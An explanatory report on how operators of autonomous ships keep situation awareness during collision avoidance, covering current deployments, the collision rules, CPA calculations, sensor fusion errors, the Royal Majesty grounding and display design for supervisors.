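# Situation awareness in the supervision of autonomous ships

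## Autonomous ships, their operators and what situation awareness means

An autonomous ship can, to a varying degree, operate without human interaction. Radar, cameras and other sensors detect the vessels around it. Software then works out whether any of them will come too close, and chooses and carries out a change of course or speed. An officer on the bridge or an operator in a control centre ashore still supervises the ship, and has to notice when the software is wrong and take control in time to correct the error.

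Doing this takes situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what is about to happen. Seafarers have always needed it, but the operator of an autonomous ship has to keep track of both the sea and the software's picture of it, and the two can differ. In collision avoidance, the operator has little time to discover a difference, because two ships six miles apart at ordinary speeds can meet in about twenty minutes.

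The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026. Under its preamble, a ship is a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that supports or replaces work the crew would otherwise do. Adding automation to a conventional ship is not enough by itself. The Code treats autonomy function by function, so one ship may navigate autonomously while an engineer on land looks after its machinery and a deck crew handles the cargo.

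### Who supervises the ship

An older IMO scheme, which dates from 2018 and became official in 2021, sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists them: a ship with automated processes and decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board, and a fully autonomous ship. Even a fully autonomous ship involves people, usually at a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which they can operate some or all of its functions.

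The four degrees describe little of what the operator does, so the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw between remote control and remote supervision is more useful here. In remote control the operator steers the ship in real time, while in remote supervision the operator watches and intervenes only when necessary. Some supervising operators follow the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over. Others stand by until the system signals that it needs help, and may then have to build up their understanding of the situation from very little. In the first case, called a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control. In the second, called a handover, the system detects the problem and passes control to the operator.

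The operator's location also matters. An officer on board can see out of the windows, can hear and feel the ship, and has only one ship to think about. A remote operator gets nearly all information through sensors and a data link, possibly from several ships at once.

### Autonomous ships in service by late 2026

Autonomous ships run on ordinary commercial routes in Japan. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the national programme MEGURI2040, reported in August that four ships were in commercial service with autonomous navigation: a passenger ferry, two container ships and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship. Two shore centres support them, one in a fixed building and one in a trailer that can be moved away from a disaster.

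The Genbu, a container ship 134.9 metres long, is the only one of the four designed for autonomy from the start. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), it began regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026, with calls at Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. The foundation rates its navigation as equivalent to "Level 4", a grade borrowed from the car industry because there is no agreed scale for ships. Level 4 means fully automated operation without human intervention, but only in a designated area and under certain conditions.

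Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the MEGURI2040 consortium, explained in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that a fully autonomous ship's bridge may be unmanned while people remain on board. The design allows them to step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable. To illustrate the smaller crew, Kuwahara described a coastal cargo ship with six watchkeepers, who work in pairs over three shifts. The system replaces one of each pair, leaving three. A photograph in The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member on the Genbu's bridge at night, watching the navigation screens. The same article calls the ships "unmanned", which is hard to square with the photograph or with Kuwahara's account.

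Norway has concentrated on moving jobs ashore one at a time. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a trial, begun in February 2026, in which one person at the company Massterly's control centre supervised the container ship Yara Birkeland and two Oslofjord cargo ships, the Marit and the Therese. That person did the chief engineer's job from shore, while the bridge teams stayed on board to navigate and avoid collisions. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, published in June by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that the Marit, built to cross the fjord without a crew, still carried two people while awaiting final approval. The next step is to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. In a demonstration in the Oslofjord in late May, a shore crew managed several vessels as a fleet, but this was not a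 routine service.

The uncrewed ships already at work are small. Marine Technology News' *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025) reported that Norway had allowed the Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel for subsea work, to operate without a support ship nearby. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) reports that it has since inspected gas infrastructure in British waters. The agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", while SINTEF presents it as an example of remote operation, so such labels don't reliably show who is doing what. Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, counted two such vessels from the same company, sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters. Control centres for uncrewed survey craft are also spreading. MarineLink's *OMS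 Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes one whose operators are certified master mariners.

Most of the new systems for large ships on the open ocean assist the bridge team, although The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* shows that at least one shipowner is evaluating an unmanned bridge. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) described the crewless ocean-going cargo ship as a longer-term regulatory and technical challenge. So in late 2026, an officer on board usually supervises collision avoidance on cargo ships, but the industry is preparing for remote operators who each keep several ships clear of traffic.

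### The rules for meeting another ship

An autonomous ship must follow the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, regardless of who supervises it. Only a few of the rules matter here.

Every vessel must keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. If the crew have any doubt whether a risk exists, they must assume it does. The classic test is the compass bearing, the direction of the other vessel measured clockwise from north. If an approaching vessel's bearing barely changes, the two will probably collide. The rules also warn against assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

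A ship's duty then depends on how the two vessels are approaching each other. When two power-driven vessels in sight of one another meet head-on, or nearly so, each turns to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel. It must keep clear, with early and substantial action, and must avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. But the stand-on vessel may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to, and must act when the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision.

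The COLREGs require ships to pass at a safe distance but do not give a minimum in miles. They leave the number to the judgement of the officer or, on an autonomous ship, to whoever sets the limits in the collision avoidance system.

### Closest point of approach

That judgement usually starts from two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the distance between two ships when they are nearest, if neither changes course or speed. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time left until that moment.

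Both follow from relative motion. Let r be the position of the other vessel, the target ship, as seen from one's own ship, and let v be the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. After a time t the target lies at r + vt, and the square of its distance is

|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

The distance is smallest where the derivative of this expression with respect to t is zero, that is, where 2(r·v) + 2t|v|² = 0. Hence

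TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the closest point has passed and the ships are moving apart. If both ships have the same velocity, v is zero, so the distance between them never changes and TCPA is undefined. The calculation also treats each ship as a point, which is harmless when the ships are several miles apart but less so when they are within a few hundred metres.

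### A crossing encounter

Take a ship, "own ship", steering 000° (due north) at 12 knots in clear weather. A target ship lies 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045°, off the starboard bow, steering 270° (due west) at 10 knots. Both are power-driven. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second:

r = (4.24, 4.24) miles

v = (−10, 0) − (0, 12) = (−10, −12) knots

r·v = −93.3 and |v|² = 244

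TCPA = 93.3 / 244 = 0.383 hours, or 23.0 minutes

r + v·TCPA = (0.42, −0.35), so CPA = 0.54 miles

At the closest point the target is to the east and slightly south of own ship, which means that own ship has crossed ahead of it. A little earlier, after about 21 minutes, own ship passes 0.7 miles in front of the target's bow. The encounter looks like this from own ship if nobody acts:

| Minutes from start | Distance (miles) | Bearing of target |
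|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 045° |
| 6 | 4.4 | 047° |
| 12 | 2.9 | 051° |
| 18 | 1.4 | 063° |
| 23 | 0.54 | 130° |

For the first several minutes the target's bearing hardly changes, so a careful officer would treat this as a risk of collision. Own ship has the target to starboard and must give way. Keeping its course and speed would take it across the target's bow, which it should avoid under the crossing rule.

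Suppose instead that own ship turns at once to 040° and keeps its speed. The relative velocity becomes (−17.7, −9.2) knots, TCPA falls to about 17 minutes, and CPA rises to about 1.8 miles. Own ship now passes astern of the target. These figures treat the turn as instantaneous, but a real ship takes time to come round and loses some speed as it does so. Each minute that own ship stays on the old course before turning reduces the eventual CPA by about 0.1 miles.

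### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer whose early work was on military pilots. Endsley's 1995 article *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment (level 1), comprehending what they mean (level 2) and projecting their status into the near future (level 3). Zhang and colleagues repeat this definition for ships.

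In the crossing encounter, level 1 is noticing a vessel on a bearing of 045° at 6 miles and registering its course and speed along with own ship's. At level 2, the operator understands that this is a crossing, that the almost steady bearing signals a risk of collision, and that own ship must give way. Level 3 is predicting that own ship will pass across the target's bow at half a mile in 23 minutes, and how a turn to 040° would change that. CPA and TCPA provide part of this prediction, which is valid as long as both ships keep the course and speed used in the calculation.

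The levels build on each other, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next. An operator may read every figure on the screen correctly and still mistake own ship for the stand-on vessel. At level 3, a supervisor must also predict what the collision avoidance system will do and when, which an officer steering by hand does not have to do.

Paragraph 4.33 of the MASS Code has the same three steps, but IMO widens the first to include "the condition of all relevant systems" as well as the surroundings, and refers to perception "in different modes of operation". An operator who knows all about the target but has not noticed that a radar has failed, or that the ship is under remote rather than autonomous control, does not have situation awareness under this definition.

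The paragraph does not specify whose awareness it means. Elsewhere the Code defines an "agent" as either a human or software, and engineers often use "situation awareness" to describe equipment. The Nippon Foundation, for example, lists "situational awareness systems" of cameras and radar among the Genbu's features. Because the term is used for both equipment and a person's understanding of events, it is easy to assume that the operator of a ship with such a system understands what is happening.

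### The facts, the ship's picture and the operator's understanding

It helps to separate three things: the ships' actual positions and movements, the autonomous system's picture of its ship and the surroundings, and the operator's understanding. The operator has to understand both the actual situation and the system's picture of it.

A small change to the encounter shows why. Suppose the ship's picture still has the target at 10 knots, but the target is really making 12. The true relative velocity is then (−12, −12) knots, which points straight from the target to own ship. CPA is zero, and the ships collide after about 21 minutes. The display still shows a CPA of 0.54 miles, so if the collision avoidance system's limit were half a mile, the software would hold its course. An operator could read the display perfectly and explain exactly why the software does not turn, but would wrongly believe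 that the ships will pass clear of each other.

The evidence that something is amiss is slight at first. After six minutes the target should have moved to a bearing of 047° at 4.4 miles. It is in fact still on 045°, at 4.3 miles. An officer on the bridge who takes a compass bearing by eye has a chance of catching this, because the measurement owes nothing to the software. A remote operator whose only view is a chart drawn from the ship's picture has no such chance. (The early turn to 040° would have been safe either way, with a CPA of about 2 miles in the true case, which is one good reason for the rule about early and substantial action.)

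Operators also sometimes misread or distrust a correct picture and intervene unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that discrepancies between human and system awareness raise stress and impair decisions. This is a reason to show operators what the system has concluded, but a weaker reason to aim for agreement itself, since the operator in the 12-knot case agrees completely with a system that is wrong. To catch that error, an operator needs some information about the target that did not come from the same faulty estimate, such as a camera view with a bearing scale or the raw radar echo.

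## How the ship's picture is formed and what is lost on the way to the operator

To check the ship's picture against independent information, an operator needs to know where each part of it comes from. The picture begins as radar echoes, radio messages and camera images. Software picks out possible vessels in each of these, groups the observations that appear to belong to the same vessel, combines each group into one position, course and speed, and projects the vessel's path. A mistake at any step tends to appear on the screen as an ordinary symbol with a plausible course line.

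### What each sensor contributes

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a system of this kind, which they tested on 135 minutes of recordings from a ship near Zhoushan in eastern China. They also discuss the limits of most of the sensors in this table:

| Sensor | What it supplies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Range and bearing of anything that reflects radio waves | Waves and rain return false echoes, and accuracy falls with distance |
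| AIS (automatic identification system) | Identity, position, course and speed, which other ships broadcast by radio | Vessels without a transmitter do not appear, and messages can be late, missing or false |
| Cameras | Appearance and bearing | Distance is hard to judge, and darkness or fog hides vessels |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Shape and distance at close quarters | Range is usually only 100 to 200 metres |
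| Satellite positioning (GPS and similar systems) | Own ship's position, course and speed | Interference or a damaged antenna can corrupt it |

At the start of the crossing encounter, with the target 6 miles away, lidar contributes nothing. A camera may not help either. The one on Liu and colleagues' ship points straight ahead and covers about 31° on each side of the bow. The target starts 45° off the bow and then draws further aft, so it would never come into view. An operator who wants to check this target by eye needs a camera that turns, or several that together cover the whole horizon.

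AIS supplies the most complete information, but all of it comes from the other ship. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) explains that the position, course and speed in each message come from the sender's GPS receiver. The IMO requires AIS on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons, so a yacht or a small fishing boat may not have it.

GPS itself can be wrong. Jamming drowns out the satellites with a stronger signal, while spoofing misleads the receiver with a fake one (ESA, *No signal left behind*, 2026). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* looked for spoofing in the AIS messages of more than 367,000 vessels. It found 31 areas with persistent abnormalities, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-scale spoofing, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. Ships have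 appeared to jump across the map, drift miles inland or circle in impossible patterns (Georgia Tech, 2026). An operator would notice a ship shown on dry land, but probably not one shown half a mile from its true position.

The operator can check AIS and GPS positions against radar, which measures range and bearing directly from own ship. If one target's AIS position is false, its AIS symbol separates from its radar echo. If own ship's GPS position is false, all the AIS symbols shift away from their echoes by the same distance in the same direction. Spoofing over a wide area may affect both ships at once and make this pattern less clear. The operator can notice either error only if the display shows AIS symbols and radar echoes separately.

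### Detection and classification

Liu and colleagues' camera software scored 94% on mean average precision, a common measure that rewards finding ships and penalises false detections but does not give the share of ships found. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) is a better guide to that share. It reports on a detector trained for one marina. The detector missed about one in ten labelled vessels, and about one in twenty of its detections was false. These rates are per image, so a boat missed in one frame may be detected in the next. But misses are unlikely to be random, since a small boat that is hard to detect in one frame will probably be hard to detect a second later.

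Performance also depends heavily on the training images. A small detection model trained on everyday photographs scored 58% on Liu and colleagues' recordings, and 91% after further training on pictures of ships.

When the system misses a boat, the operator's chart shows open water in its place. A false target appears as a symbol where there is no vessel, and it may flicker or trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. Designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. A strict setting shows fewer false targets but is most likely to drop small craft without AIS, which other sensors may not detect either.

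Classification, or deciding what kind of vessel a target is, gets less attention. The dataset *WUTDet* (2026) labels every vessel "ship", on the grounds that distant vessels show too little detail and that type matters little for avoiding collisions. The first reason is sound, but the second is overstated. Under the COLREGs, a power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, whichever side it is on. If the target in the encounter were approaching from port, own ship would stand on for a cargo ship but give way to a trawler with its nets out. Misclassifying the target would then mislead the operator about which vessel must give way, even if the target's position and course were correct.

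### Matching observations to tracks

A track is the software's record of one vessel over time. To build it, the software must decide whether a new radar echo, an AIS message and a shape in the camera image all belong to the same vessel. For radar and AIS, Liu and colleagues take the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divide each by its expected error, and combine them:

D = √[Σ (difference / expected error)²]

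The matching method rejects any pair of an echo and an AIS position with D above 3, then chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total D. The expected error in latitude is 0.005°, or 0.3 nautical miles, so an echo and an AIS position could lie 0.9 nautical miles apart, north to south, and still count as one ship if everything else agreed.

Across all the recordings, about one match in six was wrong, compared with 42% for an older standard method. The software also missed about one true match in five. Matching camera images to tracks worked 97% of the time in open water, 80% in ports and 75% in narrow channels, where several ships often lie on nearly the same bearing.

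When matching fails, one ship may appear as two nearby symbols with slightly different course lines, which is called a split track. In a swap, two ships pass near each other and their names and histories change places. The chart may still look normal, but the operator calls the wrong ship on the radio or watches the wrong one for a turn. On a video display, a wrong match labels one vessel with another's name and CPA.

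### Fusion

Fusion combines the matched observations into one estimate. Adding sensors can make the estimate worse instead of better. In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) used an uncrewed vessel with a radar that covered 1.6 kilometres and a lidar that was reliable only to 50 metres. They scored the tracks out of 100 for detecting the right targets and keeping their identities. One tracking method scored 74.3 with radar alone and 42.0 when they added the lidar.

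The software assumed that each sensor had a 40% chance of detecting a target, wherever the target was. Each lidar scan without a detection therefore counted as evidence that a distant ship was not there, and multiplied the weight of its track by 0.6. The lidar scanned about twelve times between radar scans, which cut the weight to about 0.2% of its earlier value (0.6¹² ≈ 0.002), so the track had almost vanished before the radar could confirm it again. When Larsen and Mathiassen gave the software each sensor's range, blind sectors and tendency to produce false detections, the score rose to 81.4.

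The scores come from only two sequences with a few boats, so they may not carry over to a cargo ship. The mechanism could affect any ship that combines a fast short-range sensor with a slow long-range one. The operator would see a real vessel's symbol disappear and perhaps return later under a new track number, while its echo stayed on the raw radar display.

Fusion can also spread one sensor's error. Liu and colleagues weight AIS and radar by how reliable they expect each to be:

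AIS weight = σ²(radar) / [σ²(radar) + σ²(AIS)]

where σ² is the expected squared error. Radar error grows with distance and AIS error does not, so a distant target's fused position is mostly its AIS position. (The constants printed in the paper would give AIS more than 99.9% of the weight at every distance, which does not fit the results and may be a misprint.) On a ferry that carried its own GPS logger, the typical position error was 215 metres with radar alone, 87 with AIS alone and 70 with both.

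That is a real gain when the AIS data are accurate. But suppose that in the encounter the target's AIS position is half a mile too far south. That position still passes the matching test, shifts the fused position south, and raises the computed CPA from 0.54 to as much as 0.86 miles. The single symbol on the chart does not show that the radar and AIS positions differ.

Smoothing can similarly hide the loss of a source from the operator. In a simulated loss of AIS, a track that switched straight to radar jumped 210 metres. Liu and colleagues cut the jump to 23 metres by blending the radar position with a projection of the old track. The projection's weight, e^(−λt), shrinks with the time t since the loss. The smoothed track was also more accurate. But a jump alerts the operator that something has changed, so a system that removes it should indicate the lost source in some other way.

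### How a small course error changes CPA

The last step projects each target forward on its estimated course and speed. In the encounter, if the ship's picture has the target's course of 270° slightly wrong, the computed CPA changes a good deal:

| Estimated course of target | Computed CPA (miles) |
|---|---|
| 260° | 0.98 |
| 265° | 0.76 |
| 270° | 0.54 |
| 275° | 0.33 |
| 280° | 0.12 |

The effect grows with the distance the target still has to travel. At 10 knots for 0.383 hours, a course error of 5° (0.087 radians) shifts the target's predicted position by 10 × 0.383 × 0.087 = 0.33 miles. The part of that shift at right angles to the relative motion, about 64%, changes CPA by 0.21 miles either way.

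Errors of 5° are realistic, since Liu and colleagues' fused course for the ferry with the logger was off by 9.9° on average and the speed by about 0.6 knots. This was one ship in coastal waters, and a large vessel on a steady ocean course should be easier to track. Still, a 13° error in the encounter is enough to turn a collision course into a computed pass at half a mile, or the reverse.

A display that reads "CPA 0.54" doesn't show this uncertainty. If the collision avoidance system's limit is half a mile, the distance seems to be above it, although a 5° error could put the true value well above or below the limit. The second decimal also makes the figure look more accurate than it is.

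Waiting narrows the range of possible CPAs because the target has less distance left to cover. After 12 minutes, a 5° error in its estimated course changes the CPA by only 0.1 miles. But waiting also leaves less room to turn. An immediate turn to 040° gives a CPA of between 1.4 and 2.2 miles, even if the estimated course is 10° out.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

These calculations assume that the sensors are working. In 1995, a sensor failed on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, and the crew did not notice for about 34 hours. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground off Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the accident.

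About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed since the last known point and makes no allowance for drift. It gave a one-second series of chirps and showed the letters SOL and DR on a display three inches high. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but none of them noticed the letters, even though they copied positions from the receiver onto the chart every hour.

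The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed almost exactly while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot.

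The GPS trouble the crew had seen before usually made the radar map jump about and set off the alarm, and the NTSB thought the absence of both had probably reassured them. Other evidence was available throughout. A separate radio positioning system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and a logging machine on the bridge had been recording impossible courses since the first afternoon.

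As the ship neared land, the chief officer identified a radar echo as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it. The echo probably came from another buoy, well to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act.

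The alarm is the most instructive part for autonomous ships because it shows that a check cannot detect an error in inputs it shares with the system it checks. A second collision avoidance program that read the same fused tracks as the first would have the same problem. Loran-C was useful because it was independent of GPS, and ships again need such alternatives. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports UK government advice to prepare for disrupted satellite navigation and to practise other methods.

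### Showing uncertainty, age and sensor health

The receiver on the Royal Majesty did display a warning about its state, but the coordinates beside it looked the same as usual. A better display would show uncertainty in the figures themselves. For example, it could give a CPA of "0.3 to 0.8" miles instead of 0.54 and draw the target's future path as a widening wedge. Zhang and colleagues describe a design that shows safety margins under current sensor noise as progress bars or as coloured areas on the chart.

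The display needs to show how old each position is, since an old position otherwise looks the same as a new one. It could label each target with the time since its last real observation and fade the symbol as that time grows. This time should be counted from when the sensor makes the measurement, because counting from when the control centre receives the message leaves out the transmission delay.

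A useful display of sensor health would show which sensors currently support each track. A small R, A or C beside the symbol would mark a contribution from radar, AIS or a camera, and the A would disappear when AIS data stopped. The display should treat own ship's position similarly. After a switch to dead reckoning, it could show a circle of possible positions that grows with time. On the Royal Majesty, a circle that widened by half a mile an hour would have included the shoals by the time the ship reached them.

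A warning is less useful if the operator has to open a menu to see it. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), sixteen marine engineers monitored a simulated engine room on two displays, one showing every reading and the other hiding the less important ones behind a click. They noticed two of the four faults significantly faster when every reading was visible, with no clear difference for the other two. The experiment was small and concerned engine faults, but a failed position sensor is a similar kind of problem, and the operator has no reason to look for it.

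Error ranges are based on assumptions about how a working sensor behaves, so a spoofed receiver may give a narrow range around a false position. Only a comparison with another sensor can reveal the error.

### The link to shore

A remote operator receives all of this over a data link, which adds further errors. In the encounter, the relative speed is 15.6 knots, so a picture 30 seconds old is wrong by 0.13 miles. The delay on a healthy link is much shorter, but a stalled connection or a few missing AIS messages could easily make the picture that old.

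If the whole picture is 30 seconds late and neither ship has turned, the closest point of approach (CPA) is still correct and only the time to it (TCPA) is wrong, by 30 seconds. Combining own ship's current position with a target position 30 seconds old is worse, because it gives a CPA of 0.61 miles instead of 0.54. If the target turns, the operator learns of it 30 seconds late, and any command then takes more time to reach the ship.

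Limited bandwidth forces the ship to compress its video or send fewer frames. Liu and colleagues' camera spreads its 63° view over 1,920 pixels, so a 10-metre boat seen side-on at 2 miles is about four pixels long. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels across leaves the boat little more than one pixel long. Onboard software can search the full image before compression, but the operator may then receive a box around a boat too faint to make out and have to trust the detection without being able to check it.

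Video can also freeze, and a frozen view of a calm sea looks much like a live one. A running clock helps only if the ship writes it into the image, because a clock on the control centre's screen keeps running when the video freezes. When the connection fails completely, the chart may keep moving because the software projects the last known tracks forward. After two minutes, a frozen chart would be wrong by 0.52 miles, about the same distance as the CPA. A projected chart would be more accurate until a vessel turned. By then the ship should be following its own fallback plan, and the operator needs to know that plan in advance.

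There is little direct evidence on how much these faults matter in practice. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* draws on visits, observations and interviews with more than 40 mariners, engineers and other experts on Nordic ferries and in working control centres. It found that unreliable connections, floods of alarms and fragmented interfaces added to the operator's burden when time was short. It does not establish how often these problems lead to a wrong decision.

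Adnan, Wang and Perera (2024), in *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels*, concluded from a simulator case study that limited awareness can lead remote operators to poor decisions in complex traffic. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the study compared radar alone with radar and a narrow camera view. It therefore did not test delay, although they cite it as evidence that delay and poor images change what operators do. With the camera, the operator made the more cautious choice of slowing down before turning sharply, and said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment.

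### Ship sense

Seafarers use the term "ship sense" for the information they get from being on board, including the motion of the hull, the vibration of the engines, sounds and the view from the bridge. *Advancing maritime technology* cites a 2020 study by Yoshida and colleagues, who found that sight supplied most of this information, followed by balance, the sense of heat and cold, hearing and smell.

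In the encounter, an officer on board would feel own ship heel as it began to turn, without looking at a screen. If the target altered course to starboard, it should give one short blast on its whistle, as the COLREGs require of power-driven vessels in sight of one another. A remote operator without a microphone on the ship would miss the signal and might not learn of the turn until the target's track changed.

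Researchers agree that losing ship sense is a problem but have not established how large it is. Participants in the Nordic ferry study named the loss of bodily cues as a major difficulty. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 model in which remote operators were significantly more likely than conventional crews to lose adequate awareness, but that result depends on the model's assumptions. None of this work separates the effect of losing motion or sound from the effect of a poorer view.

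The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows that the value of being on board can be overrated. The officers had a full view of the sea and lookouts on both sides, yet they still trusted the chart. But when the ship suddenly swerved and heeled, the second officer took manual control at once and the master ran up from his office. They could not ignore the motion, but it came only minutes before the ship ran aground.

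The most ambitious attempt to restore these cues is Prometheus, a workstation that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed over seven rounds of design. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes how it grew from a single screen in a van into a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and controls that give feedback through touch. The team tested it on a small autonomous ferry, the milliAmpere1, and reported substantially better awareness and a lower mental load. The article gives no figures, and because the workstation combined all these features, it is unclear which of them helped. Yoshida and colleagues' ranking suggests that the wide view matters most, but that view also needs the most bandwidth. Sound needs far less, and could at least let the operator hear another ship's whistle.

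## Choosing what to show the operator

Even with a perfect link and working sensors, an autonomous ship produces far more information than one person can read. Designers could show all of it and leave the operator to sort it out, or they could first list what the operator needs to know to do the task and then design the display from that list.

### From the task to a list of information

Analysts usually draw up the list through goal-directed task analysis. They ask people who do the job what their goals are, which decisions each goal involves, and what information each decision requires. The questions deliberately leave out the current equipment. For example, a navigator needs to know whether the target's bearing is changing, and at this stage it doesn't matter whether that information comes from a compass, a radar or a camera. According to Nasser-Dine's *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal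 Directed Task Analysis*, such a list is the first step in designing for situation awareness.

Researchers had already used the method on conventional ships. Sharma interviewed seven experienced navigators about merchant ship navigation, and *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) covers docking in waters where a pilot is compulsory. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, extends the method to the supervision of a collision avoidance system. Van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, drew on the COLREGs and on observations and interviews with 11 navigators. Van de Merwe's talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023) also lists procedures, traffic situations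 and case studies as sources, and workshops with experts as a check on the results.

Applied to the crossing encounter, with the goal of passing the target safely, an analysis of this kind might begin as follows:

| Decision | Information the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Is there a risk of collision? | The target's distance and bearing over time, CPA and TCPA, and how reliable they are |
| Which ship gives way? | The type of encounter and the type of vessel |
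| Is the system's manoeuvre good enough? | New course and speed, time of the turn, CPA afterwards, and room to turn |
| Can the system be trusted here? | Which sensors work, how old the data are, and whether they agree |
| Should I take over? | Time left to act, and what the ship will do if I don't |

An officer who steers by hand already makes the first two decisions. The other three arise with supervision, and the method is less reliable for them. Navigators can describe from experience how they avoid a collision, but few have supervised software that does it for them, because that job hardly exists yet. Their answers about supervision are therefore partly guesses.

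The list also isn't ranked by importance. As van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, it doesn't specify how much of the information to show or when. Showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, but a few isolated items wouldn't be enough to understand what the system is doing.

### Stages of information processing

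To put the list in order, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, turned to a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It divides work into four stages, and engineers use it to decide which of them a machine should take over. Van de Merwe and colleagues used it to decide which information the machine should disclose. In the version for ships that van de Merwe presented, each stage has a product that the system can show:

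| Original stage | Stage in collision avoidance | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Condition detection | Detected objects |
| Information analysis | Condition analysis | Risk picture |
| Decision selection | Action planning | Planned actions |
| Action implementation | Action control | Execution of the actions |

A transparency layer is the set of display elements that shows one of these stages. The software works from detection to action, but the display shows the plan first. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that a supervisor wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision before learning how it reached its decision. The operator therefore reads the stages in reverse order, from the plan to the analysis behind it and then to the sensor data used in that analysis.

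### The planning layer

The planning layer shows the operator what the ship is about to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues drew it on a radar screen with own ship in the centre. A line shows the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, and the letters GW beside own ship mean the plan is to give way. A table to the left lists the current and next actions, including speed. In their example, a head-on meeting, the ship is about to turn 12° to starboard. They propose this layer as the minimum to show the operator.

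In the crossing encounter, suppose the system plans to turn to 040° at once, hold that course for 18 minutes and then steer 000° again. The operator would see a line leading north-east, with a mark every 1.2 miles (six minutes at 12 knots), and the original route as a faint line to the north. The label "GW" would appear next to own ship. The table would read "now 000°, 12 knots; next 040°, 12 knots; 000° after 18 minutes".

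This layer mainly serves level 3 awareness, or projection, and the line has to be long enough to do that well. An 18-minute line just covers the closest point of approach on the new course, which comes after 17 minutes. If the system planned to keep going north, however, the line would stop five minutes short of the closest point, and the operator would not see the two ships come together. A better rule is to draw the track at least as far as the closest point.

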